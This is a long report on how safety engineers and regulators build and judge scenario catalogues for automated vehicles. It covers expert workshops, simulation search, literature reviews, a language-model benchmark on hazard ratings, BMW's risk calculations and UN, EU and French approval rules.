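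In four workshops, 16 developers and test engineers analysed ten scenes from about three hours of video. They identified 122 difficult conditions, most of which affected sensing. Only 15 came up in more than one scene. Zhu plausibly takes this as a sign that the method is good at bringing out what is particular to each scene, but it also means the list was far from finished. If each of the 15 came up twice, there were 137 findings in total, and 107 of them were conditions that came up only once. About three-quarters of the findings from further scenes would then be new, by the rule of Turing and Good from the previous section. This is a rough estimate, because different people analysed different scenes.

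Zhu did see signs of saturation at a broader level. The 122 conditions fit into eight groups, such as road conditions, occlusion and ambiguous traffic guidance. But an engineer can know that ambiguous guidance causes trouble without thinking of remnants of yellow lane markings, one of the entries in that group.

In the last workshop, after analysing a scene, the experts filled in the table without one. They found 43 conditions in that session, which was planned for 20 minutes, compared with 20 from the full method in sessions planned for 100 minutes. This suggests that much of the benefit may come from the table and less from the steps before it. It does not show that open brainstorming is better, because the experts had just practised with the table, much of the earlier time went into learning the method, and Zhu did not compare the quality of the two lists.

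One of Zhu's rules also excludes a type of accident that has already happened. To keep the work manageable, analysts studying each phase of driving assume that the vehicle carried out the previous one correctly. Cruise's robotaxi hit a woman and then pulled over with her underneath it. Under this rule, an analysis of pulling over would assume there had been no collision, so it would not consider a person under the car.

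One participant found it "sometimes difficult to decide when we are 'done' with a scenario". Zhu accepts that nobody can prove the list complete for an open world and proposes a criterion for when it is sufficient.

### Turning one hazard into many

*Workflows for safety engineers*, published by the automotive industry standards body ASAM, describes a simple way to get more from a hazard once somebody has imagined it. The steps are for users of OpenSCENARIO, a language for writing scenarios that simulators can run.

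Engineers start with a "stub", which covers only the details that matter in the moments before the supposed accident. In ASAM's example, another car overtakes the automated vehicle, merges at a short distance and brakes hard. The engineers then remove conditions they did not intend as restrictions, such as the other vehicle being a car, if a truck or motorcycle could cause the same outcome.

The same question applies to the other details. The vehicle could have joined from a slip road instead of overtaking, and it could already be much slower instead of braking hard. Removing both conditions leaves "a road user enters the lane at a short distance and is slower than the automated vehicle". This description covers the original stub, the motorway cut-in from the first section and a motorcycle that pulls out from a queue.

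The engineers then specify the context, such as a highway in poor visibility, and a condition the simulator uses to detect a hazard. ASAM's example of such a condition is a gap of less than 1 m at more than 10 km/h. They add details such as weather and roadside objects, test which parameters affect the result, and create variants.

Engineers can remove too many restrictions from an entry. If they also drop "enters the lane" and "slower", it becomes "a road user is nearby", which describes most driving and doesn't help a tester. They can also keep a restriction they haven't noticed. Asking about trucks and motorcycles might never lead them to the low, empty trailer, because "car" already seems to include a car towing one.

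To search more widely, ASAM suggests dividing the operational design domain (ODD) into classes and generating scenarios that cover their combinations. It warns that covering the ODD is not enough, because engineers still have to add objects, road users and manoeuvres. The workflow takes these from catalogues that somebody must supply.

### Searching within a scenario

A simulator can test far more variants of a scenario than people can discuss. The simplest approach is to work through a grid of values. Arab and his co-authors did this for the blocked T-junction, with 1,880 simulations.

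Physics gives a first idea of what to expect. A vehicle travelling at speed v needs a distance of v²/(2μg) to stop, where μ is the friction between tyres and road and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Dividing by v gives the time to collision at which braking is just sufficient:

TTC = v / (2μg)

At 50 km/h, this is about 0.7 seconds on a dry road (μ = 1) and about 2 seconds on snow (μ = 0.35). With less time, the vehicle can only steer around the truck or reduce the force of the impact.

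A coarse grid of 25 simulations misplaced the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable collisions by up to half a second, or 7 m at 50 km/h. A fine grid of 1,165 simulations located it much more precisely. Steering avoided the collision in 81% of the fine-grid cases, compared with 45% for braking alone. Only 22 cases (1.9%) had a collision that was unavoidable but could be made less severe. At that rate, a grid of 25 would contain about half such a case on average and could easily miss this type of outcome.

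No workshop would have produced this useful result. But the truck always moved at 10 km/h, and the simulations assumed that the sensors detected it. Even a finer grid of speeds could not have revealed a truck that the camera fails to detect or a cyclist hidden behind the truck.

Grids also become unmanageable as parameters are added. Testing every combination of ten values for each of twelve parameters would take over 30,000 years at one simulation per second. Search methods therefore run only some of these combinations. Developers define a score for how dangerous a run was, such as the smallest gap between the vehicles. The software runs a few cases, changes the parameters in the direction that made the runs more dangerous, and repeats this until it finds a failure or stops making progress.

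The kinds of failure a search finds depend on how it scores scenarios. The cut-in ranges in the first section allow the automated vehicle to travel at 130 km/h when a car pulls out 5 m ahead at 80 km/h. To avoid a collision, the vehicle would have to brake at about 19 m/s², roughly twice what tyres can achieve on a dry road. A search that rewards collisions will soon find such cases, which reveal little about the software because no vehicle could avoid the crash. A score that rewards failures a better system could have avoided is more useful to developers.

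Practitioners share this concern about realism. One specialist told Song and colleagues that critical scenarios generated by optimisation or AI can become unrepresentative of actual driving. The review *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that people in the industry, when discussing its findings, consistently questioned the realism of generated scenarios and pointed out that even simple cases need many parameters.

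A search can also keep finding one kind of failure and miss the others. If short gaps make the score worse, the software keeps shortening the gap and may never try a long gap with a low sun behind the other car. Restarting the search from different points helps, but only within the parameters that someone has defined.

### Gravel, snow and a broken bulb

*Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (Birkemeyer, King and Schaefer, 2023), a literature review, is the most direct check of automated methods against real roads. It derives two requirements from ISO 21448 and checks whether existing techniques meet them. The scenarios should cover the whole ODD and foreseeable misuse, and they should help reduce the number of unknown hazardous ones.

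They collected 892 articles published before 2023. After removing duplicates and irrelevant work, they had 159, which they sorted into five techniques:

- Data-driven methods take scenarios from recordings and were the largest group.
- Optimisation searches for parameters that make a score as high or low as possible.
- Combinational methods divide scenarios into elements and combine them systematically.
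- Expert-based methods use human knowledge to set the parameters.
- Random methods choose the values by chance and were very rare.

The reviewers also compared the articles with the five-layer model of Bagschik's group. Data-driven and optimisation methods concentrated on the fourth layer, which contains moving road users. Combinational and expert-based methods covered the layers more evenly. Temporary changes such as roadworks received the least attention overall.

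Confirming that a method covers everything in a layer would be impossible, so the reviewers looked for counterexamples. They found something relevant missing from every approach that addressed all five layers. The missing elements included gravel, yellow lane markings, a defective bulb in a traffic light, motorbikes and snow. The reviewers concluded that no automated approach modelled the real world completely, though covering a restricted ODD was possible.

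These elements are all ordinary, and experts can express them. The reviewers note that expert-based techniques could in principle include them, but that such work is limited to human knowledge and does not scale. This supports experts less than it may seem to, because the reviewers used their own expertise to think of the missing elements and so could only name ones an expert could name. They did not check whether existing expert-written catalogues contain gravel or defective bulbs. Zhu's experts did list the remnants of yellow markings, but only after watching a particular street.

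The reviewers also counted a scenario as "known" if an expert had designed it, so their finding that expert-based methods focus on known, hazardous scenarios follows partly from the definition. If an expert thought of a situation that no one had considered before, the reviewers would still classify it as known.

Optimisation finds hazardous cases but does not explore widely, while combinational methods explore widely without aiming for hazards. Data-driven methods produce realistic scenarios but depend on what the recordings contain. Birkemeyer et al. recommend combining the techniques, and ask for a way to measure the quality of a scenario set independently of the method that produced it.

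Their review defines scenario generation as choosing exact values from parameter ranges. Under this definition, generation cannot add a missing kind of situation, so it isn't surprising that the methods left some out. The reviewers suspect that some omissions also occurred because simulators cannot represent the missing elements.

Newer reviews have not reported a solution. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, reviewed 51 papers from 2018 to 2023, but they studied SOTIF as a whole and referred to Birkemeyer's group for scenario generation. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on the Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, searched the literature up to October 2025 and analysed 31 studies and ten earlier surveys. They found no standard metrics for evaluating generated scenarios and too little coverage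 of ODD-specific scenarios. *From Research to Practice* searched for work on the completeness of testing for end-to-end systems, in which a single learned model handles everything from sensor data to driving, and found one study.

### Nine language models, 3,000 hazardous events

Language models might help find missing scenarios because their training text contains far more accident reports, traffic rules and odd stories than any team could read. So far, researchers have mostly tested them on other parts of safety validation.

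*SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the largest test so far, uses 3,000 HARA cases that certified safety engineers wrote for industrial projects. All of them concern one malfunction, in which the car produces drive force that nobody requested. The models received a description of the situation, including the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, other road users, speeds and positions. They had to describe the hazardous event, name the people at risk, rate severity, exposure and controllability, and write a safety goal.

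The nine models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, Google's Gemini-3.5-Flash, the Pro and Flash versions of DeepSeek-V4, two sizes of Qwen3.5, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax-M2.7. Newer models have appeared since. Each model answered under two conditions, for a total of 18 configurations. The first condition gave it three worked examples, and the second added an instruction to write out its reasoning.

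The researchers scored the ratings mainly by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class. The F1 score for a class such as ASIL B combines the share of the model's B ratings that were correct with the share of true B cases that it rated B. A perfect score is 1. Because every class counts equally, a model can't score well by always choosing the most common one. For comparison, the researchers also wrote a few fixed rules, such as "severity is S3 if the other road user is a pedestrian or cyclist".

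| Rating | Fixed rules | Best model | Configurations that the rules beat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.113 | 0.318 | 0 of 18 |
| Severity | 0.444 | 0.514 | 12 of 18 |
| Controllability | 0.145 | 0.216 | 13 of 18 |
| ASIL | 0.171 | 0.261 | 5 of 18 |

GPT-5.5 had the best ASIL score, 0.261, and chose the right level in 41.5% of cases. For controllability, most configurations did worse than a rule based only on whether there is a driver and the distance to the other road user.

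Writing out the reasoning often made the models' ratings worse. Of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A, B or C, the models rated 14.9% as QM without written reasoning and 41.0% with it. Underrating a hazardous event in this way is more dangerous than overrating it, because an event rated QM leads to no safety goal.

Single misjudgements had large effects. In one case, a vehicle travelling at 40 km/h was already slowing down for a pedestrian or cyclist crossing 33 m ahead. The engineers rated severity S3, exposure E4 and controllability C1, which gives ASIL B. A model agreed on severity and exposure but rated controllability C3, which gives ASIL D.

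In the written descriptions, nearly all configurations identified the people at risk well, but the best average score for the causal chain and its connection to the situation was only 0.200 on a scale from 0 to 1. Wu and colleagues found that models often left out details such as a curve, a slippery surface or poor visibility. In their example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road that hits a vehicle 33 m ahead. The model described a straight road and left out both the slope and the distance. The input, as printed in the paper, mentions the distance but no slope, so only the missing distance counts as the model's error.

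*SAFARI* provides only part of the human comparison these results need. Two engineers reviewed the reference answers and agreed on about 90% of them before discussion, but they had trained together and were checking existing ratings. The specialists in Khastgir's workshop rated two events from scratch and disagreed by several ASIL levels. Engineers who took the same test as the models might well score below 90%, though nobody has reported how far below.

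For scenario catalogues, the more important limit is that the models were given the driving situation, so the test measures only how well they analyse an entry that someone has already written. A model could score 1.0 and be unable to name a single missing situation, or it might score badly and still be good at suggesting them.

### Can a model name what the experts left out?

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare models and people more directly, but on different tasks. *Text2Scenario* (2025) tested whether language models can turn a description into a script that a simulator can run. ChatGPT-4.0 succeeded in 87.31% of cases and ChatGPT-3.5 in 20.21%. Human experts, who could revise their scripts until they worked, succeeded in close to 100%. Both models are now old, and the gap between them shows how quickly such figures become outdated.

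*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) describes a way to recreate dangerous events in simulation from written reports. In most cases, the simulated vehicle committed as many traffic violations as human assessors expected. This is a good way to add known accidents to a catalogue, but each of them had already happened. *Foundation Models in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that the methods it reviewed for recreating real-world scenarios also start from recorded data and crash reports.

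*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes a tool that uses language models to carry out STPA. For emergency braking, DeepSeek-V3 listed eight losses, including fatal collisions, fines and warranty claims for worn brakes. These losses are reasonable to consider, but the list includes almost nothing about the situations in which they would arise. When the developers applied the tool to itself, the hazards it listed included safety standards that the model has invented and results that vary from run to run without the user knowing. This variation makes it harder to meet the requirement that a systematic method should be repeatable.

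*Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* is still the closest test of whether language models can find hazards that experts miss. It reported 20% more hazards than a manual analysis of emergency braking. However, a safety engineer could correct the model's output at every step, so the extra hazards may have come from the engineer or the model.

*Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records* (2026) proposes using language models to generate stories of failures for which no records exist, and using those stories to explore new kinds of scenario. It says that nobody has yet studied this. The approach would at least address the problem of missing scenarios, since it could add situations instead of varying or rating existing ones.

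Many published accounts describe the San Francisco crash, so a model in such a study that suggests "a person is trapped under the vehicle" may be repeating those accounts. The suggestion would still be worth adding to a catalogue, but it would not show that the model could have produced it before October 2023. A fair test would include models in the comparison of independent expert teams, which is still missing (see the fourth section), and check every list against incidents that happened after the models' training ended. Several models might also miss the same situations because they were trained on much the same text, just as the two defence contractors probably found the same hazards easy.

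## What do standards and regulators accept when completeness cannot be proved?

Nobody can prove that a scenario catalogue is complete, so authorities approve automated vehicles on the basis of a safety case instead. *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes this as a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. The catalogue is one piece of that evidence, alongside test results, audits and reports from vehicles already in service.

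### A limit on risk

Under ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, developers set an acceptance criterion, a limit on the harm or failures they will tolerate. They then use it to derive a validation target, such as a number of hours to drive without a failure. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* gives the example of a lane-keeping assistant that is allowed to fail once every 1,000 hours, because an attentive driver can usually correct it. Driving 3,000 hours without a failure would show with 95% confidence that the assistant fails no more often than this, according to the formula for test driving in the first section.

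A road test that measures the failure rate does not need a catalogue, because it counts every failure, whether or not anyone had listed the situation. The measured rate therefore sets an upper limit on the combined rate of failures from unknown hazardous scenarios. It does not identify any of these scenarios, and the limit holds only if customers drive in traffic similar to that in the test.

From Level 3 upwards, the tolerable rate is so low that the driving would take far too long. ISO 21448 suggests that developers break the vehicle's limit down into performance targets for its parts, but according to the same paper, the standard is vague about how to do this.

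A vehicle could also meet a limit on average risk and still be worse than a human driver at night or around people with reduced mobility. In *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems* (2022), the French transport directorate (DGITM) therefore adds "specific scenarios" that a vehicle must handle safely however rare they are. It compares them to the manoeuvres in a driving test.

The ISO 34500 series covers the scenarios themselves. ISO 34501 defines the vocabulary, ISO 34502 describes the overall evaluation process, and ISO 34503, 34504 and 34505 cover ODD descriptions, scenario categories and test cases respectively. According to BSI's *Road vehicles test scenarios for automated driving systems*, ISO 34502 offers guidance for limited-access highways and does not address misuse or the interaction between people and the vehicle. It divides critical scenarios among perception,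 traffic and vehicle control, much like the Japanese framework in the third section. A developer can follow the whole series and still miss a wrong-way driver, as the Japanese framework did.

### From hazard scenarios to a risk estimate

BMW's Personal Pilot L3 drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h while the driver looks away. BMW used the safety integrity framework to develop the system and get it approved. Moritz Werling of BMW and his three co-authors know of no approach that can be claimed to find every hazard scenario, so a regulator has approved a Level 3 system whose developers do not claim to have found them all.

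Their acceptance criterion is a "positive risk balance", meaning that the system must cause fewer injuries on average than human drivers do, with a margin:

k × λ(system) < λ(human)

Here λ is the number of injuries per hour at a given severity, and k is a safety factor greater than 1. The paper's illustrative figures for human driving are 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths per billion hours, so the system must stay below 10⁻⁸ deaths per hour. Collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent do not count against it.

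The team combines the six-layer model with field data to find hazard scenarios. It keeps the list manageable by including only details that affect the consequences of a dangerous behaviour. Rain makes a failure to brake more likely, but the team leaves it out at this stage because it treats the resulting collision as the same with or without rain. The team considers rain later, when it studies what makes the sensors fail.

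For a scenario that arises suddenly, such as a car cutting in, the risk is

injury rate = λₛ × p_b × p_c × p_i

where λₛ is how often the scenario arises per hour, p_b is the probability that the system behaves dangerously in it, p_c is the probability that a collision follows, and p_i is the probability that the collision causes an injury of the given severity.

One example is a tree that falls between the vehicle and the car ahead. The team estimates that a vehicle in a traffic jam would encounter this 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour. Even if the system never reacted, and one collision in ten caused a severe injury, the severe injury rate would be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour. That is about 0.4% of the rate of severe and fatal injuries with human drivers, so the team accepts the risk and writes no safety requirement.

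In another example, the car ahead steers around a vehicle that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens about once every 50 hours. If the system never reacted, every encounter would end in a collision, and one collision in ten would be fatal, giving 2 × 10⁻³ deaths per hour. The team allows this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human total, and solves for the failure probability:

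p_b = 10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

The system is therefore allowed to fail in one out of two million encounters with the scenario, and meeting it that many times would take 100 million hours of driving. If the sensors cannot reach the required figure, the team can remove a function from the product, such as automatic lane changes.

### Estimating a small risk from less data

To need less data, the developers test the parts separately and calculate how they work together. Suppose a vehicle has a camera, a radar and a laser scanner, and brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times. The paper estimates their failure probabilities as 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002, which avoids treating the first sensor as perfect. If the failures are independent, the probability that two or more sensors fail together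 is

p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Supporting the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, a hundred times as many encounters. The reduction in testing is even greater for the partly blocked lane, where three equally good sensors would reach a failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ if each failed no more than once in about 2,450 encounters.

The saving depends on the sensors failing independently. If the second sensor's only miss had happened in the same encounter as one of the third sensor's, the complete system would have failed once in 1,000 encounters, about 90 times the calculated rate. Such an overlap is realistic, because radar and laser scanners both sometimes have trouble distinguishing stationary objects, such as the vehicle blocking the lane, from the background. The team therefore measures each sensor's performance in the specific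 scenario. It also models shared causes of failure in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which variables influence which, with a probability attached to each link.

Before building the network, the team has to find out which conditions matter. In one example, sensor specialists suspect four influences on the distance at which a sensor detects the blocking vehicle: its sideways position, its angle, the automated vehicle's speed and rain. Changing one condition at a time in 100 trials shows that position and speed matter. A second design tests all 16 combinations of high and low values, six times each. With only 96 trials, it also reveals the effect of the angle. The paper generated the data from a known formula, apart from random noise:

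y = 3 + x₁ − 2x₂ + 3x₃ − 2x₂x₃

Here y is the detection distance, and x₁ (position), x₂ (angle) and x₃ (speed) are each set to −1 for low or +1 for high. The two terms containing the angle cancel out at low speed and add up to −4x₂ at high speed. The first design changed the angle only at low speed, where it had no effect. Even careful testing can therefore miss a combination. Testing every combination solves that problem for the four conditions on the specialists' list, but not for a fifth that they forgot.

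Finally, a simulation draws concrete scenarios at random from the estimated distributions and counts the collisions and injuries. If the total over all hazard scenarios meets the criterion, BMW can release the system. But a scenario that nobody listed adds nothing to the total, like the forgotten condition in the previous section. The team relies on field monitoring to catch such omissions after release, and can switch the system off on particular stretches of road.

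### What the UN rules require

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for automated driving systems in June 2026. One of the two sets of rules, UN Regulation 185, is for countries where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries on 30 July 2026, and the regulation will enter into force six months later, at the end of January 2027, unless more than a fifth of them object.

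Global Technical Regulation 26 extends to countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, but it does not apply there automatically. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country starts its own process for adopting all or part of the text, and a country that decides it cannot do so explains why to the forum.

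*Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, published by GlobalAutoRegs, reports a Japanese co-chair's explanation at a UN meeting that the rules rely more on the safety case, the manufacturer's safety management and in-service reporting than on strict pass/fail tests. The manufacturer therefore writes the catalogue. *UNECE WP.29 R185 Requires Coverage*, by Foretellix, a company that sells software for measuring coverage, quotes the main passages of the rules. The manufacturer must describe how it identifies, generates and selects scenarios for normal driving, critical situations and failures, and state the "methodology, metrics, and targets used to determine reasonable ODD coverage". Assessors then judge the combined coverage of simulation, track tests and road tests.

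A spreadsheet of situations that engineers happened to think of would not meet these requirements. But the manufacturer chooses the metric and the target, and the assessor has to decide what is "reasonable". In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on both points, which GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records. One proposal encourages manufacturers to explain their choice of scenarios and justify the number, but removes an earlier reference to statistical methods for setting the sample size. A second lists four things to consider when judging coverage, none of them enough alone: the operating environment, the vehicle's abilities, the types of scenario and the rules of the road. Neither proposal gives an assessor a figure to compare with the manufacturer's.

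The rules also contain lists that experts negotiated. One table in the draft describes the behaviour of animals on the road in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists. In May 2026 an expert from Sentient Futures proposed adding animals to the definition of "other road user". Some delegates asked whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group put off the decision until July. The minutes of this discussion are public, but experts usually decide what goes into a catalogue through similar discussions without public minutes.

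The manufacturer has to keep its safety claims valid after approval, when software and operating areas change. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, outlines the draft's reporting duties, which are prompt notification of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events and periodic reports on trends. A catalogue that was not updated from those reports would soon contradict the safety case it is meant to support. The UN group also plans to amend the rules, with final drafts due by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

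### The EU's list and the situations beyond it

In the EU, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already applies, in a version last consolidated on 24 March 2026. It combines a list written by regulators with a duty to go beyond it. DGITM divides the relevant provisions roughly as follows:

| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| remaining risk | the manufacturer sets acceptance criteria, using accident data, the performance of careful human drivers and the state of the art where available |
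| individual tests | lane changes, turns, a braking vehicle ahead, a crossing pedestrian or cyclist, motorway entries, exits and toll stations |
| families of situations | the vehicle detects and responds to other road users, obstacles, accidents, roadworks, police officers, emergency vehicles, signs, malfunctions, rain, snow, fog and changing light |
| everything else | further scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the ODD, including failures and traffic hazards |

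The regulation in the last row comes closest to requiring completeness, but it covers only what is "reasonably foreseeable". Before October 2023, few people would have foreseen a robotaxi pulling over with a pedestrian underneath it, but every developer can foresee it now. Each published incident adds to what counts as foreseeable, so a catalogue that met the requirement one year may fall short the next. The regulation's introduction also calls for regular review of the types of use it covers, and for evidence that the system stays safe throughout its lifetime.

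The regulators' list of scenarios has gaps. *Driving scenarios for safety demonstration of automated systems* points out that most scenarios on the list involve only the automated vehicle and one other road user. The paper adds vehicles that hide someone from view or block the intended manoeuvre.

Regulators still write new lists by hand. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves without a driver and adds a list of tests for them. In one test, an object lies in the car's path in up to eight places, including behind a curve, at the top of a downward ramp and in the middle of a parking space. The car must stop, then continue once someone has removed the object.

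The places are well chosen, but the manufacturer specifies the size of the object. The object represents the "smallest relevant object", which the regulation defines as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and react to. A system that cannot detect a toddler sitting on the ground could therefore pass this test with a larger dummy. It would still break the general requirement to avoid all collisions in its path, but this test would not reveal that unless the authority added a smaller dummy.

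### How France argues for completeness

French rules cover whole transport systems, such as a driverless shuttle on a fixed route. *Safety demonstration of automated road transport systems (ARTS)* (2022) presents DGITM's method for finding scenarios for these systems. The method combines road layouts, vehicle manoeuvres, traffic hazards, visibility problems and malfunctions. For example, a shuttle turns right, a cyclist rides up beside it, a parked van hides the cyclist, and the shuttle loses its connection to the control room.

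DGITM calls this an "expert opinion" method because people choose the values on each axis and do not need real traffic data. The method also leaves out probability at first, so that nobody drops a scenario just because it sounds unlikely.

The next step turns the list into an argument by requiring every generated scenario to enter the quantified risk analysis, where analysts estimate its frequency and severity. They can call a scenario implausible or its consequences minor, but they must record that judgement. Under this rule, the bad-weather cases that the hard-shoulder team's filters deleted would have stayed in the analysis, with a label that a reviewer could challenge.

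Analysts then adapt the work to the route. For instance, they need to reassess junctions only if the route has many more of them than the vehicle's approval assumed, or if speeds, types of road user or obstructions to the view differ substantially. They can also inspect a fixed route in person, which they could not do for a car that may drive on any motorway in Europe.

DGITM intends the combinations to be exhaustive but says the list is "not fixed" and needs additions from experience. The first version left out emergency vehicles, police officers and remote intervention, which DGITM planned to add in annexes. It also excluded the manoeuvres a vehicle makes to reach a safe state after losing a function, and passengers getting out after an emergency stop, though DGITM remarked that risks during or after a safety manoeuvre might deserve more work. Twenty months later, a Cruise robotaxi dragged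 a woman along the road during such a manoeuvre.

### Designing to the test

If the scenarios are public, a manufacturer can tune its vehicle to pass them without making it safer in other situations. In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had cheated by programming diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. Even without cheating, engineers who keep fixing whatever fails on a published list will end up with software that suits the list. The pass rate then overstates how well the vehicle copes with other situations, and a pass becomes weaker evidence of safety as the list becomes better known.

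Keeping the list of scenarios secret would make it harder for manufacturers to design vehicles just to pass them, but outsiders could not point out what is missing. Regulators instead publish the scenarios and vary the tests. For self-parking cars, the approval authority sets the pass/fail criteria and can demand further scenarios from within the operational design domain (ODD). Proposed guidance for the UN rules would let assessors change starting conditions, parameter ranges and surroundings to check whether the manufacturer's evidence is representative (GlobalAutoRegs). These checks could include conditions at and beyond the edges of the ODD. The European Commission (2025) has also published guidance on the tests that approval authorities carry out themselves.

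Varying the gap or the speed in a cut-in will expose software tuned to one set of values, but assessors can find a missing kind of situation only by thinking of it themselves. Another Commission proposal, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), suggests that assessors consider the system description, the safety concept and the claims in the safety case when choosing scenarios. The manufacturer wrote all three, so an assessor who relies only on them may repeat its omissions. The fault-tree experiments in the fourth section suggest that assessors would do better to write down their own scenarios before reading the manufacturer's documents.

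Audits examine how the manufacturer produced its list of scenarios, which is harder to tune for than a fixed set of tests, but they work only if the auditor is independent. Consumer Reports warns that in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the company alone decides whether its vehicle is safe enough. It also objects that the UN draft's benchmark, a competent and careful human driver, means little without objective criteria to measure it.

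In-service reporting is the one check that does not depend on a list of scenarios, but the evidence may come from a crash that injures someone. At the rate Cruise estimated for collisions like the one in San Francisco, a fleet of 1,000 robotaxis each driving 50,000 miles a year would have between one such collision every two years and five a year. Regulators can learn from the first one only if the report explains what happened. Consumer Reports therefore asks for details such as whether the vehicle had left its ODD and whether a remote operator was involved. It also asks for the total miles driven, because risk is hard to judge from a crash count alone.

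Other manufacturers also need to hear about it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, France submitted a paper on coordinating scenario libraries to the UN working party in January 2024, and a UN task force on exchanging scenario-relevant information is due to first meet on 17 December 2026.
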